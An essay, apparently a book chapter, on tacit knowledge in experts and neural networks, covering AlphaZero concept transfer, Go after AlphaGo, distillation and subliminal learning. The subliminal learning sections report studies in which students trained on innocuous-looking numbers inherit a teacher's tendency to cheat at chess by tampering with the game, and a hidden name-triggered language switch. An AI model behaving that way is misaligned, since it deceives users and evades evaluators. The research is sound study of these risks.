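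That trial compared practice against words, so it can't show whether adding words to the practice would have helped. Whether they help probably depends on the cue. A single printed sheet made novices good at sexing chicks from pictures, without feedback, because it directed them to one strong contrast. In the retina quiz, people who had both a tutorial and practice with feedback still scored barely above chance. A fair test would use the same images and give separate groups the words, the practice or both.

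### AlphaZero's lessons for four grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and to teach people those ideas without naming them.

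AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. Let $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ the activations at the same point in an inferior line. The researchers looked for a concept vector $\mathbf{v}$ by solving

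$$\min \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^- \quad\text{for all } t \le T.$$

The result is a direction that uses as few neurons as possible and along which the preferred line scores at least as high as the other line at every step. A list of zeros would satisfy this condition, so a usable version has to require some margin between the scores. For plans that work by preventing something, the preferred line must instead score no higher than the other. Lomasov and colleagues used a similar method to look for knight outposts, but experts first had to sort positions by whether they contained one. Here AlphaZero's search separates the examples, so nobody needs to know what the concept is.

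Most vectors found this way are useless or familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether the concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, whose first-choice move matched the finished program's in under 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished program on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

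The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found a set of basic directions $\mathbf{u}_i$ for each. The novelty score compares how well each set can rebuild the concept vector:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}_i^{\text{AlphaZero}}\Big\rVert^2.$$

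A positive score means that the human games leave more of the vector unexplained. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. But a high score only suggests that an idea is new to people, because a grandmaster may understand a plan that rarely comes up in games.

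Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each worked through puzzles based on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described any of the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

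| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(Schut and colleagues give the last change as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Together, the players went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

All four players improved, but the sample is tiny. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because changes in whole puzzles that fit those counts can't have a standard error much below 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than it appears. The player who started weakest also gained the most and the one who started strongest gained the least, a pattern that luck tends to produce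 in a short test.

The missing control group is the bigger problem. The grandmasters may have learned to expect strange, quiet moves from this set of puzzles without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players look for unobvious moves anyway. That partly answers the objection, but a grandmaster who has just scored 0 out of 12 has a strong reason to try something different next time.

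The researchers did use a control in the experiment with networks, training some student networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Compared with these, students trained on a concept's positions improved more both on that concept and on random positions, so the chosen positions seem to have been better lessons in general. The grandmasters could have benefited in the same way. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to other difficult positions would have shown how much of their gain was specific to the concepts.

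The scoring also adds uncertainty. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the study, reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. In those cases they already had the idea but misjudged its value.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which provokes a pawn move in front of Black's king, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better if the pawn has moved and lost if it hasn't. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice next to White's own king.

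Chess players can explain each of these plans move by move, but it is much less clear what the two have in common, as Schut and colleagues admit. They suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but that description also fits a great deal of other good chess. Still, one player improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on this concept. If that gain is real, the player learned from examples something that neither the player nor the researchers can define.

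### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger sample, since every professional could study strong programs in the years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021, using a modern program to estimate how good each move was. Players' moves began to improve noticeably after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from previously recorded games more often, and their new moves were better than before.

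The increase in novelty doesn't quite rule out memorisation, because a move memorised from a computer at home is new to the record the first time someone plays it in a tournament. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues also found that professionals improved most in the early part of the game, where positions repeat and a memorised answer is most likely to be useful. But opponents soon leave any prepared sequence, and a player who has memorised a strong move without understanding it will often waste its advantage.

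Professionals have probably gained both a stock of moves and some better judgement, but researchers can't cleanly separate the two using tournament games. The tournament data also have no control group, because all professionals got access to the programs at about the same time, and training may have improved for other reasons. To separate the two, researchers could give players unfamiliar middle-game positions that no program had analysed for them, and compare those who had trained heavily with programs to those who hadn't.

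### Distillation

Machines can learn from each other's outputs too. In distillation, researchers train one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, often to get a smaller or cheaper model. If the teacher gives each possible answer $i$ a probability $p_i$ and the student gives it $q_i$, training reduces

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i,$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

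Suppose the teacher is given a handwritten 2 and assigns a probability of 0.90 to "2", 0.08 to "3" and 0.02 to "7". An ordinary label would contain only the "2", but the teacher's probabilities also show that this particular 2 looks a little like a 3. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues showed in 2015 how much a student can learn from such information. They removed every 3 from the images they used to train it. The student at first answered "3" too rarely, but after they adjusted a single number to correct this, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in a test. It had learned to do so from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for other digits.

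The student may reach its answers by a different computation, especially if it is much smaller than the teacher. To get the same computation, engineers can copy the teacher's weights. They can also train a student to reproduce the teacher's activations, and the student doesn't need to match all of them. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), researchers gave a teacher a bias and had students match its activations on a random subset of dimensions. With 500 or more dimensions, the students were nearly as biased as the teacher. The bias largely disappeared only when the students matched a single dimension.

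### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Imitating outputs can also partly copy an internal state. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning.

Researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a student model on the remaining replies, meaning they trained it a little further. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and never saw the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and over 60% of the time afterwards.

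Other researchers confirmed the result for animals and extended it to politicians (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*). Students named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of replies when trained on numbers from an ordinary model, and in about 78% when trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred him. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell one animal-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Its area under the curve was 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

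Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical argument for why this can happen. Suppose the teacher and the student both start with the weights $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, and the teacher's training changes them by a small amount $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$. On unrelated inputs, the teacher's outputs then change by roughly $J\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, where $J$ is the table of how much each weight affects each output. One small step of training on those outputs changes the student's weights in proportion to $J^\top J\boldsymbol{\Delta}$. The overlap between the two changes is

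$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}\cdot(J^\top J\boldsymbol{\Delta}) = \lVert J\boldsymbol{\Delta}\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, and moves partly along it whenever the unrelated outputs differ at all.

A simple model might have two weights, answer a number question with their sum, and have a liking for owls equal to the first weight. If the teacher's first weight goes up by 1, its number answers also go up by 1. A student that learns to match these answers will raise both weights by 0.5, because both contribute equally to the sum. Its liking for owls therefore rises by half as much as the teacher's, although nobody trained it on owls. In a model whose number answers depend on weights unrelated to owls, matching the answers would leave the student's liking for owls unchanged.

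The argument covers only one small training step, while real training runs take thousands of large ones. It explains why a shared starting point should help, but it can't predict how strong the effect will be.

### Skills through unrelated text

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried two tasks that take some learning, because a liking for owls involves little skill.

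The first skill was counting how often a letter occurs in a string of about a dozen words. The original model got 27.3% right. The researchers trained a teacher that got 95.2% right, had it answer everyday instructions, and removed anything to do with spelling or counting letters. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time. In an earlier version of the experiment, the student scored 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6%.

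In the second task, the model had to predict the output of a small network with random weights, so no model could have encountered the task before. Dubiński and colleagues measured the share of the variation in that output that a model's predictions explained ($R^2$). The teacher reached 0.92 after 50,000 examples, and a student trained on unrelated text generated by the teacher reached 0.38. A linear formula fitted directly to the examples reached 0.27, so the student had learned a little of the pattern that a linear formula misses.

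That student had learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens. A student that learned only from the words the teacher wrote picked up the format of the answers but scored 0.00. As with the missing 3s, the probabilities contained information that was absent from the teacher's choices.

A skill that is passed on without a description may still be describable. The random network has only 420 parameters, so someone could write it down completely, but the student acquired part of it without seeing any of them.

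### When subliminal learning fails

The effect depends heavily on the setting. In the original experiments, a preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, which has a different base model, so researchers thought transfer required a shared base. That requirement now looks slightly too strict, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer of preferences for trees, colours and animals between different small models. A statistically significant effect can still be small, however, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that transfer between different base models was weak.

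Some models barely respond even when teacher and student share a base model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a clear effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. Replacing the numbers with chess moves weakened the effect. Few of the chess continuations were fully legal, so they were poor training in chess. A few animals, including dogs and elephants, became less popular after students trained on their numbers.

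The method of fine-tuning matters as well. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual way to fine-tune with less compute, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds a product of two thin matrices, $W' = W + BA$. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning can adjust 16 million numbers, while the smallest adapter, of rank 1, has only 8,000.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning was strongest with LoRA adapters of intermediate rank and vanished with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison but tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each rank. They found that transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks instead. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat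 as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

The effect isn't limited to LoRA. Feng and colleagues also got it from high-rank students by penalising large changes to the weights or by giving them more distinct examples. Their hypothesis, which fits their results, is that all these measures favour simple solutions. A student with few numbers to adjust can't fit thousands of lists one by one, and the simplest way to make them all more likely may be to become more like a model that loves cats.

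What the student learns may also appear only in the context it was trained in. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen". With that instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of replies about its favourite animal. Without it, the figure was 12.9%, close to the original 8.9%. Switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for the animals they tested this way.

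Some traits don't pass from teacher to student. Researchers can often produce a preference by adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to a model's activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when this fails for an animal, as with raccoons and frogs, a preference for that animal also fails to transfer through the teacher's numbers. It concludes that the student in effect learns the teacher's steering vector.

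Skills fit that account less well. Dubiński and colleagues searched for the best single steering vector for predicting the random network. The vector matched the student on ordinary inputs, but on inputs outside the training range its $R^2$ fell to 0.11, compared with 0.29 for the student. For letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8% and the student 59.8%.

In some similar experiments, the data turn out to be related to the trait. In one described by Feng and colleagues, a teacher with a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to refer to it. Models trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference, even when they are unrelated to the teacher. Later checks found faint traces of the preference in the remaining text, which people and language models could often identify. In these cases, the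 models may be learning in the ordinary way from hints that the filter missed.

### What else the student picks up

An apprentice who copies a surgeon's grip may also copy her habit of skipping a check. A student model can likewise pick up unintended traits from its teacher, and a person reading the training data may see nothing wrong with it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when a student acquires a teacher's preference, its preference for similar things tends to rise too. The training can also affect how a model answers. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen students trained on numbers from an animal-loving teacher gave a proper one-word answer only about half the time, down from 99%. Students trained on numbers from teachers with a favourite politician refused political questions less often.

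Dubiński and colleagues tested a more serious trait. They steered a teacher model to cheat at chess against a strong program, in a setup where it could win only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the position. They then trained students only on the teacher's lists of numbers. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from teachers without this tendency.

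They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered 23.5% of such prompts in French and never did so for prompts with men's names. Someone who tested the student without using a woman's name would have found nothing unusual.

A rising score on a task is good evidence that the task can be learned from the material. The letter-counting student improved by more than 30 points, but that result doesn't show how it counts, which part of the everyday answers taught it, or what else those answers changed. Only separate tests can detect other changes, and somebody has to think of each trait before testing for it.

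## Whether network internals resemble tacit skill

If trained networks are like human experts, researchers should expect to find features in them that nobody can label. The argument has four steps:

1. Experts have skills they cannot put into words.
2. The reason is how the brain stores those skills, so trying harder to describe them would not help.
3. Trained networks store their skills in a similar way.
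4. Researchers should therefore expect networks to contain states that no verbal label describes adequately.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, comes closest to defending all of this. Cheng compares a language model to a master craftsman and holds that the valuable part of their ability is the part nobody can write down as rules. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave an influential account of how such skills might be stored, but drew a much weaker conclusion. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also expect networks to have features without names, but for the opposite reason, that machines and people divide up the world differently.

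The ball players who misdescribed their own gaze show that some skilled people can't say what they do. It is harder to show that the way the brain stores the skill causes this.

### Many weak constraints at once

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, divides mental work between a conscious processor, which follows instructions step by step, as a novice follows a recipe, and an intuitive processor, which handles perception, fluent speech and "practically all skilled performance". He proposes that the intuitive processor works like a network of simple units, whereas cognitive scientists had traditionally assumed that it unconsciously follows rules that use the same concepts as the expert's conscious thinking. Each connection in the network is a soft constraint. A positive connection between two units means that if one is active, the other should be too, and a negative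 connection means that if one is active, the other should not be.

One of his examples is a network based on people's descriptions of imagined rooms, with 40 features such as having a window or containing a toilet. When researchers specify that a room has a ceiling and an oven, the network settles on a room that also has a coffee pot but no computer. It does this by looking for the combination of features with the highest "harmony", a score for how well they satisfy all the constraints together. A simple version of the score is

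$$H = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,a_i a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between features $i$ and $j$.

Suppose the connection between "oven" and "computer" has a strength of −2, and the one between "desk" and "computer" has a strength of 4. In a room with only an oven, adding a computer lowers the score by 2, so the network leaves it out. If the room also has a desk, adding a computer raises the score by 2 (−2 + 4), so the network includes it. A rule such as "kitchens have no computers" would exclude the computer regardless of the desk, but other constraints can always outweigh a soft one.

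This would explain why an expert can't give the reason for a judgement. Forty features have 780 possible pairwise connections, and the judgement may depend on all of them at once.

But Smolensky's examples also show that an observer can describe such a network quite well. No unit in the room network stands for a bathroom, but one of the combinations with high harmony is a typical bathroom, and the network fills in missing details as if it knew what bathrooms are like. Another network answers questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Its designers spread Ohm's law over many units, each representing one permitted combination of changes. The network always answers as the law requires if the question is properly posed and there is enough time, but when the information is contradictory, it satisfies as many constraints as it can and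 may break the law. Ohm's law therefore describes briefly and accurately what the network does under good conditions, although the network never looks the law up.

Smolensky denied only that intuition has a "complete, formal, and precise" description in the concepts an expert consciously uses. He accepted descriptions that are partial, informal or approximate. The label given to a network feature is all three, so his theory gives little reason to expect such labels to fail.

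### Expert systems built from interviews

Smolensky said he was setting out this view rather than arguing for it, but he listed the reasons researchers had given up on unconscious rules. Two came from experience with AI programs. Those built on such rules seemed too inflexible to match human experts, and putting expert knowledge into rules seemed impractical for many important subjects, such as common sense.

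The best-known programs of this kind were expert systems. In the 1980s, engineers interviewed specialists, wrote down what they learned as rules of the form "if X, then Y", and had computers apply them. In *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), Seymour Papert tells the history of AI as a fairy tale and credits expert systems with the most "fame and fortune" of any approach descended from symbolic AI. Expert systems worked in some narrow fields but never became a general method. Cheng considers this proof that expert knowledge cannot be written as rules.

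The history doesn't establish that, because an interview can fail even when a short rule exists. A ball-catching robot built from interviews with ball players would have watched for the highest point of the flight and missed the ball, although the rule players actually follow can be stated in one sentence. Kurt Fenstermacher made the general point in a 2005 paper whose abstract appears in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*. He argued that a person's inability to explain some knowledge does not imply that nobody can represent it formally.

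Rule-based programs also had faults unrelated to tacit knowledge. For example, a program whose rules are all correct may still fail on an unusual case they don't cover. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), the computer scientist John McCarthy found Smolensky's proposal plausible enough to be worth exploring, but in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988) he objected that networks seem to deal with only one kind of brittleness.

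Cheng cites Subbarao Kambhampati's 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge*, in support, but the article makes a different argument. Kambhampati agrees that hand-written knowledge failed for tasks such as recognising faces, because people have no conscious theory of how they do them. Networks succeeded at these tasks once the internet supplied enough labelled examples. But he uses "Polanyi's revenge" to mean that AI researchers then started using learning for everything, including tasks whose rules people already knew. He mentions a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle has simple rules, and companies that turn their written procedures into data so that a network can learn the procedures from it.

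A network that has learned a company's written procedures may be as hard to interpret as any other, even though a manual describes those procedures. The difficulty of interpreting a network is therefore poor evidence that its skill can't be described, which weakens the analogy between networks and experts with tacit knowledge.

### Cheng's proof

Cheng also offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
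2. There would then be a set of readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the supposition, so nobody can fully explain a language model.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models are precisely the ones that rules can't capture.

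The proof uses "expert system" in two senses. In step 3 it means any possible set of readable rules, and in step 4 the systems that engineers actually built. Someone in 1900 could similarly have argued that a powered aeroplane would never fly, because none had flown yet.

A complete set of rules for a language model exists, because a computer runs the model by following exact instructions on stored numbers. Cheng can reply that nobody can read those instructions as an explanation, but then the proof depends on what "readable" means. A person could understand any single rule in a set of a billion short rules, but reading them all at one per second would take almost 32 years. If such a set counts as readable, the record of expert systems doesn't rule it out, because engineers working from interviews never wrote one nearly that large. If it doesn't count, the proof shows at most that no short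 set of rules matches a language model.

The conclusion also equates the valuable part of a model with the unexplained part, which the proof does not show. Suppose a set of rules correctly predicts how a model translates 95 letters out of 100 and fails on the other five, which contain puns. The rules are incomplete, but they describe most of what makes the model valuable to a translation company. Cheng accepts that partial explanations have scientific value, and a feature label only has to be a partial explanation.

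Cheng's other argument concerns the structure of skill. In an ancient Chinese parable, Cook Ding cuts up an ox with perfect ease. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force he applies and the wear on the blade, and each of these affects the others. Cheng argues that words and rules are discrete while such relationships are continuous, so nobody could write the skill down even in principle. (Elsewhere Cheng says that a thick enough manual could do it in theory.)

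Quantities that depend on each other are not hard to write down as such. Suppose the best wrist angle $x$ and the best force $y$ satisfy

$$x = 10 + 0.5y, \qquad y = 4 + 0.2x.$$

The angle and the force depend on each other, and two short equations state the relationship exactly. Their solution is an angle of about 13.3 and a force of about 6.7. A real cut involves many more variables, and nobody knows the equations, but that doesn't show that the relationship can't be described. Smolensky, whom Cheng cites for the idea of continuous coupling, also described his networks with equations.

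Cheng also denies that a language model could explain itself, appealing to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem is that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, with rules a computer could check, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor disprovable. It doesn't prevent a system from containing a description of itself, and programmers have written short programs that print their own code. Cheng argues that a larger model couldn't explain the first one either, because someone would have to explain the larger model. But people can test an explanation without understanding its source. For example, researchers can test a model's explanation that a certain component counts characters by altering the component and checking whether the line breaks move.

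The best way to repair Cheng's proof is to drop the history and argue from length. Cheng mentions a 2025 theorem of this kind, which says that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. A counting argument gives the idea. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, holds 24,000 bits, so there are fewer than $2^{24{,}001}$ different texts of up to that length. But there are $2^{30{,}000}$ different ways to answer 30,000 yes-or-no questions. The share of these ways that a single page could describe exactly is therefore less than

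$$\frac{2^{24{,}001}}{2^{30{,}000}} = 2^{-5{,}999}.$$

So almost every possible pattern of answers is too irregular for a one-page description. But training favours regularities in the data rather than picking patterns at random, and a regular pattern can have a short description however many cases it covers, as the school method of addition does. The repaired argument makes it plausible that no short text describes everything a language model does. Whether a short text can describe one ability or feature depends on the case. Researchers could test a description by building a program from it, running the program in place of the relevant part of the model, and measuring how much of the ability remains.

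### Brains and networks compared

Trained networks resemble skilled brains in that both can learn from examples without being given a rule, and both spread what they learn over many elements, as Chang and Tsao found for faces in the macaque brain. Cheng adds that a master's corrections resemble the error signal in training, and that an apprentice's sudden insight resembles a sharp drop in a network's errors. This comparison is loose, since training corrects a language model at every token, while a master comments only occasionally.

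Smolensky was cautious about likening his networks to brains. He listed general features they share, such as large numbers of continuously varying quantities and knowledge stored in adjustable connections, but he also listed differences. Unlike the units in his networks, neurons have positions in space and connect densely to their neighbours. Neurons also use many types of signal and combine them in complicated ways, while his units use one type and add up their inputs.

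Today's language models also differ from Smolensky's examples. The circuit network has two-way connections, and its units change their values hundreds of times before settling on an answer. A language model doesn't settle like this, because it sends activations forward through its layers once for each token. Smolensky's theory also isn't independent evidence that human intuition and networks are alike, because he modelled intuition on networks.

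For describing a skill, the most important difference between a network and a human expert is access. Researchers can record every activation in a network, change one number and run the same input again, as often as they like. They can't alter one neuron in a radiologist and have her read the same mammogram again with no memory of the first reading. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) describe how researchers can study a network as biologists study organisms, by dividing it into working parts, locating the functions and testing them through systematic manipulation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly describes a cycle in which researchers combine several kinds of experiment, test hypotheses and refine their theories.

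Kästner and Crook warn that this takes much more time and labour than developing a single explanation method. Most feature labels get far less work, since a language model typically writes them after reading a handful of passages once. The argument from experts assumes that description fails despite serious effort, but nobody has seriously tried to describe most unlabelled features.

Networks also lack a human body and upbringing. Lowney (2026) recounts in *The Rise of the Machine* that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers would never drive cars, because driving relies on human skills that nobody can turn into explicit instructions. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Dreyfus may still have been right that nobody can write out the instructions, since these cars rely heavily on networks trained on examples. But a machine evidently doesn't need a human body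 to drive, and it may drive differently from people.

This difference could make labels either easier or harder to find. Cyclists can't apply the balancing rule quickly enough while riding, but an observer can take as long as needed to describe a network. However, a network trained only on chess positions may have learned patterns that people never needed to name. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so its patterns are more likely to match existing words. Where a word is missing, the cause would be that the network's experience is unfamiliar to people, which is a reason to doubt that the network resembles a human expert.

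### From silent experts to unlabelled features

Even if brains and networks stored skills in the same way, the conclusion about labels wouldn't follow. Most of the human evidence concerns people who can't report what they do, whereas a feature label is an observer's description. Observers have stated the rules for catching a ball and balancing a bicycle. If these cases are a guide, researchers should be able to describe many processes that a model can't report, as they did for how Claude wraps lines of text.

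First impressions of mammograms are a closer match, because neither the radiologists nor the observers can yet say what the cue is. Such cases are fewer, and recent enough that better experiments may still identify the cues.

The argument also moves from skills to parts of skills. Catching a ball is a skill, whereas a feature is one small part of a network's processing, more like the activity of a group of neurons. A skill can be simple to describe even if its parts aren't. Smolensky's example is a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained in 1986 to put English verbs into the past tense. Anyone can say what the network does, but one of the properties it uses to represent a word is "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which refers to how the lips and tongue shape three successive sounds. No ordinary speaker would mention this when explaining how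 to form the past tense, though a phonetician can describe it exactly.

Smolensky's theory suggests one reason why short labels might fit features badly. He imagines taking a network's pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee. The remaining pattern represents coffee, but it includes details specific to coffee in a cup, such as brown liquid touching porcelain, that would be missing for coffee in a can. Labelling this pattern "coffee" would be roughly right, but an exact description would need to be longer.

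Philosophers who attribute tacit knowledge to networks often mean something that researchers can describe. Lam (2022), in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, takes the term from Noam Chomsky's linguistics, where speakers tacitly know grammatical rules that they can't state. On Lam's view, an explanation of an AI system expresses a rule, and researchers show that the system tacitly knows the rule by locating it inside the system. Methods that offer only statistical support for an explanation, such as LIME, don't establish this. LIME makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple formula to the system's answers, much as Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to clinicians' judgements.

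An unlabelled feature therefore doesn't count as tacit knowledge in Lam's sense merely because nobody has yet stated the rule. Budding's example in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* is a network that has learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers need special tools to find the rule inside the network, but they can state it once they find it. The argument from experts depends on the rarer case, in which no description fits the structure that guides the network's behaviour.

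### Tests for one poorly labelled feature

Suppose an automated pipeline labels a feature "apologies". In a detection test, a judge using this label correctly flags 30 of 50 active passages and wrongly flags 20 of 50 inactive ones, for a score of 0.60, barely above chance. Some of the active passages contain no apology, such as "I waited until eight, but nobody came" and "The brochure had promised a sea view". Each of the four reasons a label can fail requires a different test.

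| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder created the feature | Train new autoencoders from other random starting points, then reduce the feature's activity in the model | The direction does not reappear, and the model's replies hardly change |
| The label is badly written | Write rival labels and try them on new passages | One of them scores well |
| The feature mixes unrelated things | Sort the active passages into groups and label each group | The list of labels scores well, and the feature affects the model differently in each group |
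| No word exists for the feature | Train people to sort passages by example, without a label | They succeed on new passages, though no written label scores well |

Researchers should look for artifacts first, since there is no point in polishing a label for something the network doesn't use. To compare the original direction $\mathbf{u}$ with a direction $\mathbf{v}$ from a new autoencoder, they can calculate

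$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically score within about 0.016 of zero, and even the best match among a million random directions would usually be below 0.1. A match of 0.9 would therefore be very unlikely to arise by chance. It wouldn't prove that the network uses the feature, because autoencoders can also find regular directions in an untrained network. Researchers would still need to reduce the feature's activity while the model answers the disappointed hotel guest, and compare the effect with an equal change along a random direction.

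Researchers could improve the feature's label by writing pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. If the feature is active on "The brochure had promised a sea view" but not on "The brochure had promised a sea view, and we got one", disappointment probably matters. Suppose that, using the new label "someone has failed to keep a promise or an arrangement", they correctly identify 45 of 50 new active passages and wrongly flag 5 of 50 inactive ones. The label's accuracy is 0.90, which suggests that the feature can be described in words.

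Even if no label or list of labels fit the feature, people might still be able to learn the pattern. Researchers could show volunteers 200 passages, ask them to sort each into one of two unnamed groups, and tell them after each answer whether they were right. A control group would do the same with the correct answers shuffled. If the first group then sorted new passages correctly 85% of the time and the control group did no better than chance, the first group would have learned something nobody had put into words, much like an apprentice whose master can't explain the trade. Researchers could then ask these volunteers what they had looked for, and some might supply the missing label.

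If the volunteers failed, the result would be harder to interpret. People might be unable to learn the pattern, or it might consist of many weak cues that a computer can add up but a person can't, as seems to be the case when identifying a person's sex from retinal photographs. Or 200 passages might be too few, since professional chick sexers practise for months.

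## Relying on a skill that nobody can explain

Hospitals let radiologists act on impressions they can't fully explain. If that is reasonable, it may seem just as reasonable to rely on a network that reads the same images equally well, even if nobody can explain how. This argument works even if networks don't resemble brains, as long as whatever justifies trust in the radiologist also holds for the network.

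### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuitions often work, such as firefighting commanders. The two nevertheless agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening or what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. The person doesn't have to be able to name the cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

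Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. A building that is about to collapse probably gives early signs, and a commander who misreads them soon learns of the mistake. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock followed expert forecasters for years and found that they predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think such events are too complex to forecast. Forecasters also get little useful feedback, because it arrives late and is often ambiguous.

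A person's certainty is weak evidence that the conditions are met. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together, so even weak evidence can make people very confident if it is consistent.

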